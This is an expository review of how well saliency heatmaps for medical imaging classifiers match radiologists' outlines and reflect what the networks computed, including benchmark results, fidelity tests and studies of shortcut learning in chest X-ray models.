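*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) is the founding benchmark for chest X-rays. For its dataset, CheXlocalize, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Both groups knew which findings were present. The researchers took the first group's outlines as the correct answer and scored the second group and the heatmaps against them in the same way. The human benchmark is therefore the level of agreement between radiologists, which is well below the perfect score of 1.

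The seven methods were Grad-CAM, its relatives Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP, occlusion, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's output with its output for a reference image. Saporta and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three convolutional architectures, and the other four on DenseNet-121 only. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best, so they compared that combination with the radiologists.

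The test conditions somewhat favored the heatmaps. Each heatmap was averaged over many trained networks, and heatmaps from a single network had lower overlap for all ten findings. The main comparison also left out X-rays where one side had no region to compare, so that the network's classification errors would not count against its heatmaps. Even so, Grad-CAM's overlap was on average 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

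Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, list the hit rates from the benchmark for nine of the ten findings:

| Finding | X-rays with the finding | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 175 | 90.3% | 97.2% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (heart and central chest) | 297 | 81.8% | 95.7% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 83 | 74.6% | about 77% |
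| Consolidation | 35 | 73.8% | 51.0% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 120 | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 177 | 50.1% | 87.0% |
| Airspace opacity | 309 | 49.8% | 55.9% |
| Pneumothorax | 10 | 39.2% | 100% |
| Lung lesion | 14 | 29.0% | 85.0% |

The tenth finding was support devices, such as pacemakers and breathing tubes. Although the network detected these accurately, with an AUROC of 0.969, the heatmap's peak fell on the device only 35.5% of the time, while the radiologists scored above 90%.

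Grad-CAM's hit rate was significantly lower than the radiologists' for seven findings and significantly higher for none. It was higher for consolidation, but not significantly, and that result rests on 35 X-rays. The heatmaps' overlap was significantly worse than the radiologists' for five findings but significantly better for atelectasis and consolidation, where it was 128.1% higher.

Heatmaps are probably not better than radiologists at finding consolidation. The two groups of radiologists seem to have had different drawing habits. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, compared 1,294 pairs of their outlines and found that the second group's were typically 68% as large as the first group's. At that ratio, the overlap cannot exceed 0.68 even if the smaller outline lies entirely inside the larger one. A large, smooth heatmap region may fit a generous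 outline better than a tight outline does. The radiologists' highest average overlap for any finding was 0.72, for enlarged hearts.

Drawing habits don't explain all of the disagreement, though. For consolidation, the point the second group marked fell outside the first group's outline about half the time, so there may be no single region that "a radiologist would mark".

### Small lesions, odd shapes and unsure networks

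Saporta and colleagues also examined how heatmap overlap varied with the size and shape of the abnormality. They rescaled each feature of the outlines to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate regression for each. Overlap rose by 0.57 from the smallest abnormality to the largest, fell by 0.43 from the most compact to the most elongated, and was 0.26 lower for the least rectangular outlines than for the most rectangular. The gap between heatmaps and radiologists also varied with size and shape. Because the regressions were separate, they don't show how much each feature matters when the others are held fixed.

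One would expect this pattern from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. In this study the grid was 14 × 14, and software stretched it over X-rays that were usually about 2,000 pixels wide. A radiologist who reviewed the heatmaps often found one large blob where the patient had several separate patches of disease.

Heatmaps also tended to be more plausible when the network was more confident, but the relationship was weak. Across all findings, the rank correlation between the network's probability and the overlap was 0.285, where 1 would mean identical ordering. For pleural effusion, it was 0.69. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because the analysis blanked any heatmap whose probability fell below a cutoff, which set its overlap to zero. For hits, the researchers found a positive correlation for only four of the ten findings. They suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use alongside confident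 positive predictions, but they don't consider them reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

### How much of the score is just the usual position?

The heart is in roughly the same place on every frontal chest X-ray, so a method can locate an enlarged heart without using anything specific to the patient. Gosai and colleagues laid an 8 × 8 grid over the CheXlocalize X-rays and asked GPT-4 for the square where a given finding was most prominent. For enlarged hearts, the model consistently chose central squares and scored 89.1%.

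Qiu tested whether the position of a heatmap's highlighted region adds anything. The test draws a box around the region and compares it with boxes of the same size in a shifted position, a random position and the centre of the image. If the best of these controls does as well as the original box, the heatmap's position has added nothing. The X-rays came from the dataset that CheXNet used, which has 984 boxes drawn by radiologists.

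An overlap of at least 0.1 counted as a success. Averaged over eight findings, Grad-CAM succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 36% for the best control for each finding. The class activation map succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 37% for its best controls. On a similar measure, a box in a fixed position succeeded on every enlarged heart. Of the other seven findings, the two methods reliably beat their controls on only two to four, depending on the network and the measure.

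The result on CheXlocalize was worse. On one measure, Grad-CAM succeeded 59.8% of the time and its displaced boxes succeeded 60.6% of the time. Radiologists can pass this test much more often. When Qiu treated one group of radiologists' outlines as predictions of the other group's, the outlines beat their own displaced boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings.

Overlap scores also depend heavily on the cutoff, the value above which a heatmap pixel counts as highlighted. *BrainFusionNet* uses 40% of the maximum. Qiu tried several cutoffs on the same class activation maps. At 50% of each map's range, the typical box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's, and at 75% it was 1.45 times as large. The higher cutoff raised the share of boxes with an overlap of at least 0.1 from 53% to 59%, but lowered the share with an overlap of at least 0.5 from 14% to 6%. Either cutoff can therefore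 look better, depending on how much overlap is required, and overlap scores from papers that use different cutoffs can't be compared.

Like the hit rate, the pixelwise AUROC needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a random pixel inside the lesion has a higher heatmap value than a random pixel outside it. *Cancer Detection in Breast MRI Screening via Explainable AI Anomaly Detection* (2025) used it to score heatmaps from three models. Heatmaps tended to be worse for breasts with small or multiple lesions, so thresholding on chest X-rays does not fully explain the poor results for small lesions.

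### Comparing heatmaps with eye movements

Eye tracking records where a radiologist looked before reaching the conclusion that an outline records. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) tracked the gaze of five radiologists as they read chest X-rays, then compared the gaze maps with Grad-CAM maps and with attention maps from a network with built-in attention. On one measure, the agreement between these maps and the radiologists' gaze was comparable to the agreement between radiologists.

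That measure was "shuffled", meaning it used gaze from other images as the comparison, so a heatmap scores little for marking the places where people look on every X-ray. This deals with the same problem as Qiu's displaced boxes and makes the result more impressive than a raw match would be. However, the comparison did not separate the findings, so a heatmap could match the overall gaze pattern and still highlight the wrong area for a particular finding, such as pneumonia. Radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule things out, so matching their gaze is different from marking the disease.

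### Has the gap narrowed since 2022?

Heatmaps of ordinary classifiers still locate abnormalities less accurately than radiologists do. In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues measured Grad-CAM hit rates on CheXlocalize of 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The 2022 averages over the nine findings in the table were 59.9% for heatmaps and 80.1% for radiologists. The mix of cases and the training data differ, so the small changes mean little, but nothing suggests that heatmaps are catching up.

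General-purpose models were further behind in 2025. In the grid test, GPT-5 scored 49.7% within a month of its release, GPT-4 scored 39.1%, and MedGemma, a smaller model that Google trained on medical data, scored 17.7%. Picking squares at random would have scored 11.9%. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at locating findings whose position varies, and only 6.3% of its answers were anatomically implausible, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4. For example, both models placed one pneumothorax in the patient's shoulder. The test measures how well a model locates a finding when asked, but the model might not use the square it names as evidence when making a diagnosis.

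Training on expert outlines narrows the gap. *CheXseg* (2021) combined these outlines with Grad-CAM heatmaps to train a network that draws regions. The network closed 57.2% of the gap in overlap between the best method trained without outlines and radiologists, and it beat the radiologists on atelectasis, airspace opacity and pleural effusion. However, such a network locates disease without explaining why a separate classifier gave its answer.

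In mammography, *LENS* (2026) tested a network whose own scores for small patches of the image serve as a heatmap. On 193 mammograms with radiologists' boxes, the heatmap's peak fell inside a box 73.1% of the time, though the overlap was only 0.245. The peak fell inside a box most often for suspicious calcifications (87.5%). Among named lesion types with more than two cases, it did so least often for architectural distortion (42.9% of 14 cases), where the breast tissue is pulled out of shape. The rate was 86.5% when the network's prediction was correct and 36.5% when it was wrong.

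Locating abnormalities with heatmaps is much harder in three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a 3D convolutional network, 50 from each of three datasets. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none highlighted the core of the lesion. The paper reports better results for the attention maps of its own transformer, which processes the scan slice by slice.

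Many datasets have no outlines, so nobody can measure plausibility on them. *MammoDiff* (2026) acknowledges this more openly than most papers. It had no lesion outlines for its mammograms and no radiologist ratings of its maps, so it presents the maps as illustrations and avoids the word "localisation".

### What agreement with a radiologist can't establish

A heatmap can fall outside the radiologist's outline and still correctly show what the network used. A large pleural effusion may push the heart towards the other side of the chest, and radiologists treat that shift as a sign of the effusion. If a network also relied on the shift, a faithful heatmap would highlight the heart and count as a miss. Similarly, Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists detect a pneumothorax partly from the absence of the normal lung pattern near the edge of the chest.

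A low score also doesn't show whether the model or the heatmap method is at fault. Saporta and colleagues worry most that a sound model will be rejected because of a bad heatmap method.

A high score also doesn't show that a heatmap reflects the classifier's reasons. Qiu built a map that uses no information from the classifier. It compares each patch of an X-ray with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays and highlights the unusual ones, using a network trained without diagnostic labels. On average, 50% of its boxes reached an overlap of 0.1 with the radiologist's, about the same as the class activation map's 48%.

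Qiu multiplied this map by one from the classifier, and the combined method, PACE, raised the figure to 60%. Qiu then covered parts of the X-rays to see which areas changed the classifier's score. PACE matched those areas less well than either the class activation map or Grad-CAM did.

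## Do heatmaps reflect what the network computed?

Qiu's PACE map shows that a heatmap can become more plausible while becoming less faithful to what the network computed, so researchers need to test fidelity separately. They either alter the network's weights and check that the heatmap changes, or alter the image where the heatmap is brightest and check that the network's score changes.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

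Everything a network learns in training is in its weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights with random numbers and recomputed the heatmap for the same image. If the new heatmap looks like the original, the original can't have depended on what the network had learned. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output down to the first layer, and also one layer at a time.

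In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Their example is CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the heatmaps stay the same after such training, they explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map, discarding negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels. Its map hardly changed however many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map. Both guided methods draw crisp outlines of the objects in an image, and an edge detector, which uses no network or training data, gives very similar results.

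With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird in one example was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the attributions became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A user who sees only absolute values could mistake a randomised network's heatmap for a trained network's.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the result depends on the task. The original experiments used handwritten digits and photographs with one central object. An untrained network responds to the digit because nothing else is in the picture, and a trained network should respond to it too. The two heatmaps will look alike even if the method is faithful.

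Yona and Greenfeld built tasks with a known correct answer. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was untrained and only the espresso after training, so it passed the test of whether a heatmap depends on the model. Plain gradients also passed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a heatmap should depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can separate good methods from bad ones.

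Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in how the test measures change. A common measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch:

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{c + 2\,m(A)\,m(B)}{c + m(A)^2 + m(B)^2} \times \frac{d + 2\operatorname{cov}(A,B)}{d + \operatorname{var}(A) + \operatorname{var}(B)}$$

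Here $m$ is the mean of a patch, var its variance, cov the covariance of the two patches, and $c$ and $d$ are small constants. Identical maps score 1. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about 0, so the second fraction is almost 0 and the maps count as completely different. Noise therefore gets a nearly perfect result in the randomisation test, although it explains nothing. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass.

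Their other objection is to randomising layers from the top down. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a stretch of smooth lake in a photograph, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap leaves the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some similarity between the two heatmaps is then a sign of fidelity. In a ResNet-34, whose shortcut connections carry signals past each layer, randomising a layer sometimes left the class scores largely unchanged, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed largely unchanged too.

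Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that replaces patches of the image with blurred copies and tracks the network's score. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on the blurring test. At least one of the two tests must be measuring something besides fidelity.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes to the randomisation test. The first averages over many samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the second replaces the similarity measure with the rise in the heatmap's complexity after randomisation. A failure is still worth investigating, but a pass shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way, not that it marks the right pixels.

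### Deleting and restoring pixels

The deletion test ranks the regions of an image by their attributions and removes them in that order, recording the network's confidence after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should collapse early. The summary figure is the area under the resulting curve,

$$A_{\text{del}} = \int_0^1 p(x_q)\,dq$$

where $x_q$ is the image without the top fraction $q$ of its regions. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the regions in the same order, so there a larger area is better.

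A network might have a confidence of 0.9 in pneumonia for an X-ray split into four regions. Deleting the regions in one order lowers the confidence to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an area under the confidence curve of 0.275. The reverse order might give 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, with an area of 0.65. The first ranking is more faithful. But 0.275 means little without the area for a random order as a comparison, because some networks lose confidence quickly whichever regions are deleted.

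Removing a region also means replacing it with something else, and the network may never have been trained on images like the result. A drop in confidence could come from the missing evidence or from the unusual replacement.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the method of removing image patches matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Three methods replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded patches from the transformer's calculation, so they needed no replacement.

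With black patches, deleting in random order gave an area of 0.355, and the six class-specific heatmaps scored between 0.346 and 0.358. By this test, none was much better than chance. The black patches were far outside the normal brightness range and seem to have ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. When attention masking was used with the same network and heatmaps, random order scored 0.512 and the two best heatmaps, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, both scored 0.336.

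Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods also changed with the filler, but the changes at the top were small. The same two methods led under all four options, with overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods more clearly, but that doesn't prove the separation is correct. Missing patches are also unusual input for a network trained mostly on complete images.

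*Back to the Baseline* (2025) gives broader evidence on rankings. It tested nine fillers on a convolutional network and a vision transformer and concluded that deletion depends too much on the filler to be reliable for either model. Insertion was more stable, though less so for the transformer.

### Retraining without the pixels

Training on the altered images is one way to make them familiar to the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new network on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. A sharp drop means the removed pixels held information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere. According to Poolpol and colleagues' summary of the results, several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking.

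The test takes a lot of computation. The benchmark repeats the training five times for each method and each level of removal, so testing eight methods at five levels would take 200 training runs. The test can also miss features the network used if other features carry the same information, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. For example, a network trained on X-rays with the right lung removed could learn to find bilateral pneumonia in the left lung, even if the original network had used only the right.

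That example shows a more basic difficulty, which is that the retrained network is not the one the heatmap explained. ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels are informative about the disease, whereas a clinician wants to know whether the original network relied on them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the scores have a persistent bias linked to how blurry a heatmap is, and that the same bias affects ROAD, a removal test designed to avoid both retraining and unnatural fillers.

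### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, conducted a broad medical study of these questions in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021). They tested eight methods on two public datasets, one with 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax and the other with 14,863 for pneumonia. The methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, smoothed integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM, and XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but highlights whole regions.

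The study used four criteria, each with its own pass mark:

- **Utility** is agreement with the radiologists' outlines or boxes, a form of plausibility. To pass, a method had to beat a single "average" mask, made by averaging all the outlines in the training and validation data and then used unchanged for every patient.
- **Randomisation** follows Adebayo and colleagues' cumulative procedure. To pass, the maps before and after randomisation had to be less alike than the method's maps for two randomly chosen X-rays.
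- **Repeatability** compares maps from two networks of the same design, trained separately from different starting weights. The pass mark was a structural similarity of 0.5.
- **Reproducibility** compares maps from two different designs, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, with the same pass mark.

Each cell below gives the result for pneumothorax, then pneumonia.

| Method | Utility | Randomisation | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
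|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| SmoothGrad | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Integrated gradients | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | fail / fail | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / pass |
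| Guided backpropagation | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail / fail | pass / pass | pass / pass | fail / pass |
| XRAI | pass / pass | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass |

No method passed every test. XRAI agreed best with the radiologists and was the most repeatable, so a hospital choosing on those two criteria would have picked it, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets.

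Arun and colleagues measured utility by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the highlighted pixels lie inside the outline and cover most of it. For pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.224, the average mask 0.142 and the worst method 0.024. A U-Net, a network trained specifically to draw outlines, scored 0.404. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519, the average mask 0.465 and a dedicated detection network 0.596. The researchers recommend using such dedicated networks whenever the aim is to locate disease.

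They also scored heatmaps from networks with random weights. On the pneumonia data, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients agreed better with the radiologists' boxes when the network was random than when it was trained. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation showed no significant difference between the random and trained networks. Training therefore didn't produce the agreement between these heatmaps and the radiologists' boxes.

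Guided backpropagation passed Arun and colleagues' randomisation test, although it had failed in 2018. The pass threshold probably explains some of the difference. A method passes if its similarity score falls below a threshold based on how alike its maps for different patients are. This threshold is very low for a noisy method, whose maps are never alike, and easier to meet for a method that outlines the ribs and heart on every X-ray. Binder and colleagues showed that noise helps a method when similarity alone is the score, but Arun and colleagues' threshold can remove that advantage.

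The repeatability results are weaker evidence against the heatmaps. Smoothed gradients had a similarity of just 0.176 between two networks trained on the same pneumothorax data, compared with 0.976 for the U-Nets. But the U-Nets had all learned to draw the same outlines, mostly on an empty background. Two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not agree across models. They consider some agreement desirable, and it is for a doctor whose software is updated, but agreement doesn't measure how faithfully a heatmap reflects what the network computed.

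### Changing the dose and the angle

A fairer consistency test keeps the network fixed and changes only the image. Lago and colleagues at the FDA did this with simulated mammograms, so they could vary the radiation dose without exposing patients. They used 150 images, half with one lesion in a known position. The detector had been trained on fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius, and the team tested it on lesions of 5 mm to make the task harder.

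One study compared two variants of the class activation map. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and weights each part by its effect on the prediction. Eigen CAM uses the dominant pattern in the feature maps, without using the prediction.

The detector's accuracy remained stable when the dose or angle changed, but its heatmaps changed. The team turned the rotated heatmaps back before comparing them, and all three similarity measures (SSIM, overlap and mean squared error) fluctuated notably across the tests. One of the illustrated rotations was 50 degrees, far more than a patient would move, so the dose results are more relevant to practice. A doctor who saw the same lesion at two doses could get different explanations for the same answer.

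The fidelity tests randomised layers of the detector and, separately, masked the area where the heatmap was brightest. Masking the area that Ablation CAM highlighted lowered the detector's accuracy, while masking Eigen CAM's area left accuracy largely intact, so the detector did not need that area. Lago and colleagues conclude that Ablation CAM has higher fidelity. It was also more plausible than Eigen CAM.

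Accuracy is informative only in the masking test. Randomising the layers ruins the detector whatever the heatmap looks like, and the team notes that accuracy alone would have given both methods a good result there. Their choice of examples is less convincing. In two images, masking the brightest area didn't change the prediction. The team describes one example as high fidelity because its heatmap changed a lot after masking, and the other as low fidelity because its heatmap changed little. An ordinary deletion test would count the unchanged prediction against both. The team also cautions that a loss of accuracy in these tests can have several causes besides a change in the detector's reasoning.

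### When two methods disagree

A user without time for these tests might compute heatmaps from two methods and check whether they match, but often they don't. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5.

The paper argues that much of this disagreement should be expected, because a plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, while SHAP measures the effect of replacing a region with content from other images. Before treating a difference as real disagreement, it proposes checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, that they use comparable baselines, and that each method's result barely changes when it runs with many more samples.

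Heatmap methods can also disagree enough to reverse a conclusion about networks. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and each network reached an AUROC above 0.99. They then measured how much heatmaps from early in training overlapped with heatmaps from near the end, using 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

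With LayerCAM, which weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, InceptionV3 was the most stable (0.777, against 0.699 for DenseNet201). With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable (0.690, against 0.643). For COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. Either ranking would be accurate, so a developer could report the more favorable one. Elangovan and Ting want anyone who claims stability to name the heatmap method used. Their experiment can't show which changes in the heatmaps were correct, because the networks' weights changed between the two stages and the evidence the networks used may have changed too.

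The same ambiguity affects a comparison of three lung cancer models in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026). The models' predictions agreed at a rate above 0.99, while their LIME explanations shared less than 0.26 of their signal. The paper concludes that the models reached the same diagnoses through different visual reasoning. Some of the difference may instead come from LIME, because its explanations depend on random samples and on how the software divides the image into superpixels. Running LIME repeatedly on a single model would show how much.

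### Fidelity for transformers

Evidence on transformers is newer and less settled. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much information from each patch reaches the class token. The resulting map is the same for every class. Gradient attention rollout makes the map specific to a class by using the gradients of that class's score.

On the breast MRI scans, plain attention rollout had a deletion area of 0.413 (lower is better), compared with 0.512 for a random order and 0.336 for both Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout. Poolpol and colleagues then averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes to remove class-specific information. This worsened gradient attention rollout to 0.409 and Grad-CAM to 0.475, so much of their advantage came from that information.

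*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) also favours Grad-CAM. On blood cell and breast ultrasound images, the most faithful combination was Grad-CAM with DINO, a transformer that first learns from unlabelled images. This does not necessarily contradict Chapagai and colleagues, whose Grad-CAM maps for a transformer were almost uniform. A deletion test uses only the order of the patches, so a map that looks uniform to a doctor can score well if its tiny differences rank the patches correctly. The studies also used different networks and images.

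Attention rollout has had mixed results elsewhere. On everyday photographs, *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) found it less faithful than LRP (0.269 against 0.340, where higher is better). In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a small transformer with attention rollout had less than half the deletion area of either family of convolutional networks, where lower is better. That comparison doesn't separate the quality of the heatmap from the behavior of the network, since a network that loses confidence easily will have a small deletion area with almost any heatmap.

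*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with attention rollout on a partly transformer-based network that outlines foot ulcers. Grad-CAM matched the wounds more closely, but attention rollout scored higher on faithfulness, measured as insertion area minus deletion area (−0.069 against −0.116 on 200 images). The paper calls the methods complementary and reports both. However, a faithful map should have a positive score, and both scores were negative.

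## Can a heatmap reveal a wrong prediction or a shortcut?

People use heatmaps to look for flaws in a whole model, such as reliance on a text marker, and for errors in individual predictions. Developers look for flaws in the model before anyone uses it on patients. They have thousands of labelled images and can edit them or retrain the model. A radiologist who wonders whether the model is wrong about one patient has only one image, one heatmap and no correct answer to check against. Heatmaps have given developers useful leads, although other tests provided most of the evidence in the best-known cases. For detecting errors in individual predictions, heatmaps have so far added almost nothing to the model's own confidence.

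### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, which had supplied CheXNet's original data; Mount Sinai Hospital in New York; and a network in Indiana.

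A model trained at NIH had an AUROC for pneumonia of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. A model trained at Mount Sinai dropped from 0.802 to 0.717 when tested at NIH. A model trained on both hospitals together scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone, 0.733 on NIH's alone and 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined made it seem more accurate than it was at either one.

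The model had probably learned to tell the two hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. In the combined data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

They then varied the pneumonia rates. Each training cohort had 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise. Still, it's hard to see why the two AUROCs would move in opposite directions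 unless the model was using the hospital as a shortcut.

Heatmaps played a small part in the study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. To see which parts of the image revealed the hospital, they computed class activation maps on a 7 × 7 grid for 100 NIH X-rays. On average, 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% probability, and the corners contributed especially strongly. When the researchers adjusted the maps to show only the most influential cells, some highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right.

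These maps explained the network that identified hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia, so they show only that the shortcut was available. The evidence that pneumonia models used it comes from the external tests and the altered pneumonia rates. The maps also show why a heatmap might miss this kind of shortcut. If a hospital's scanner settings or image compression leave traces across nearly the whole image, no single bright spot will look suspicious.

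Zech and colleagues found another shortcut only when they looked through the X-rays themselves. A network could separate portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours.

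### COVID-19 models that relied on markers and borders

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited models meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In the data used for such models, the positive X-rays could all come from one source and the negative ones from another, so a network could score almost perfectly just by recognising the source. The team built a model representative of dozens of published studies and varied it slightly to produce hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

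They first tested the models on external data. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, reported that the models performed well on new images from the original data but that their accuracy fell by half on data meant to represent new hospitals. It gave no exact figures, and if accuracy literally halved, even an excellent yes-or-no classifier would do about as well as random guessing. Models trained on a second dataset, which came from a single region and was supposed to be less prone to the problem, also did worse on external data.

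The external test showed that the models had learned something that didn't transfer, but not what it was. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text markers, arrows, the corners of the image or the patient's diaphragm, which the models may have been using as shortcuts.

The team then changed the images to check these candidates. Generative networks, which learn to produce realistic images, made COVID-negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. As Physics World reports, the altered X-rays typically fooled the original models, so the networks must have changed features that those models used. The researchers also swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which confirmed that the models depended on the markers. A heatmap alone could not have confirmed this, because a heatmap method with poor fidelity can highlight a marker that the model ignored.

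Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the Allen School that a model may seem to work well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only across many. Ordinary test sets don't expose them either, because validation and test images often contain the same shortcut as the training images, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). Accuracy therefore stays high until the model is used somewhere the shortcut is missing.

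A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can measure its effect without a heatmap. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) did this for chest drains. When the study excluded X-rays with drains, pneumothorax detection got worse on two public datasets.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

Zech and DeGrave had reason to suspect a problem before they computed any heatmaps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the developer suspects nothing. They built flawed models on purpose, so they knew what was wrong with each one.

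In one task, models sorted hand X-rays into five age groups by bone development. As a shortcut, the researchers added a hospital tag reading "MGH" to the training images of children before puberty. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or blurred the background. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the model had placed in other groups. They counted a model as flawed if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the pre-puberty group, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10% for every shortcut and group.

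When a flawed model relies on a tag in the image, the ideal heatmap highlights only the tag. Heatmaps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had structural similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 to this ideal. A developer who suspects the tag and looks at images that contain it therefore has a good chance of seeing it highlighted.

Sound models produced similar heatmaps. When the tag was in the image but the model didn't rely on it, the heatmaps still had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 to the map that highlights only the tag. A highlighted tag alone can easily be a false alarm, so it calls for a further test, such as covering the tag and checking the model's output.

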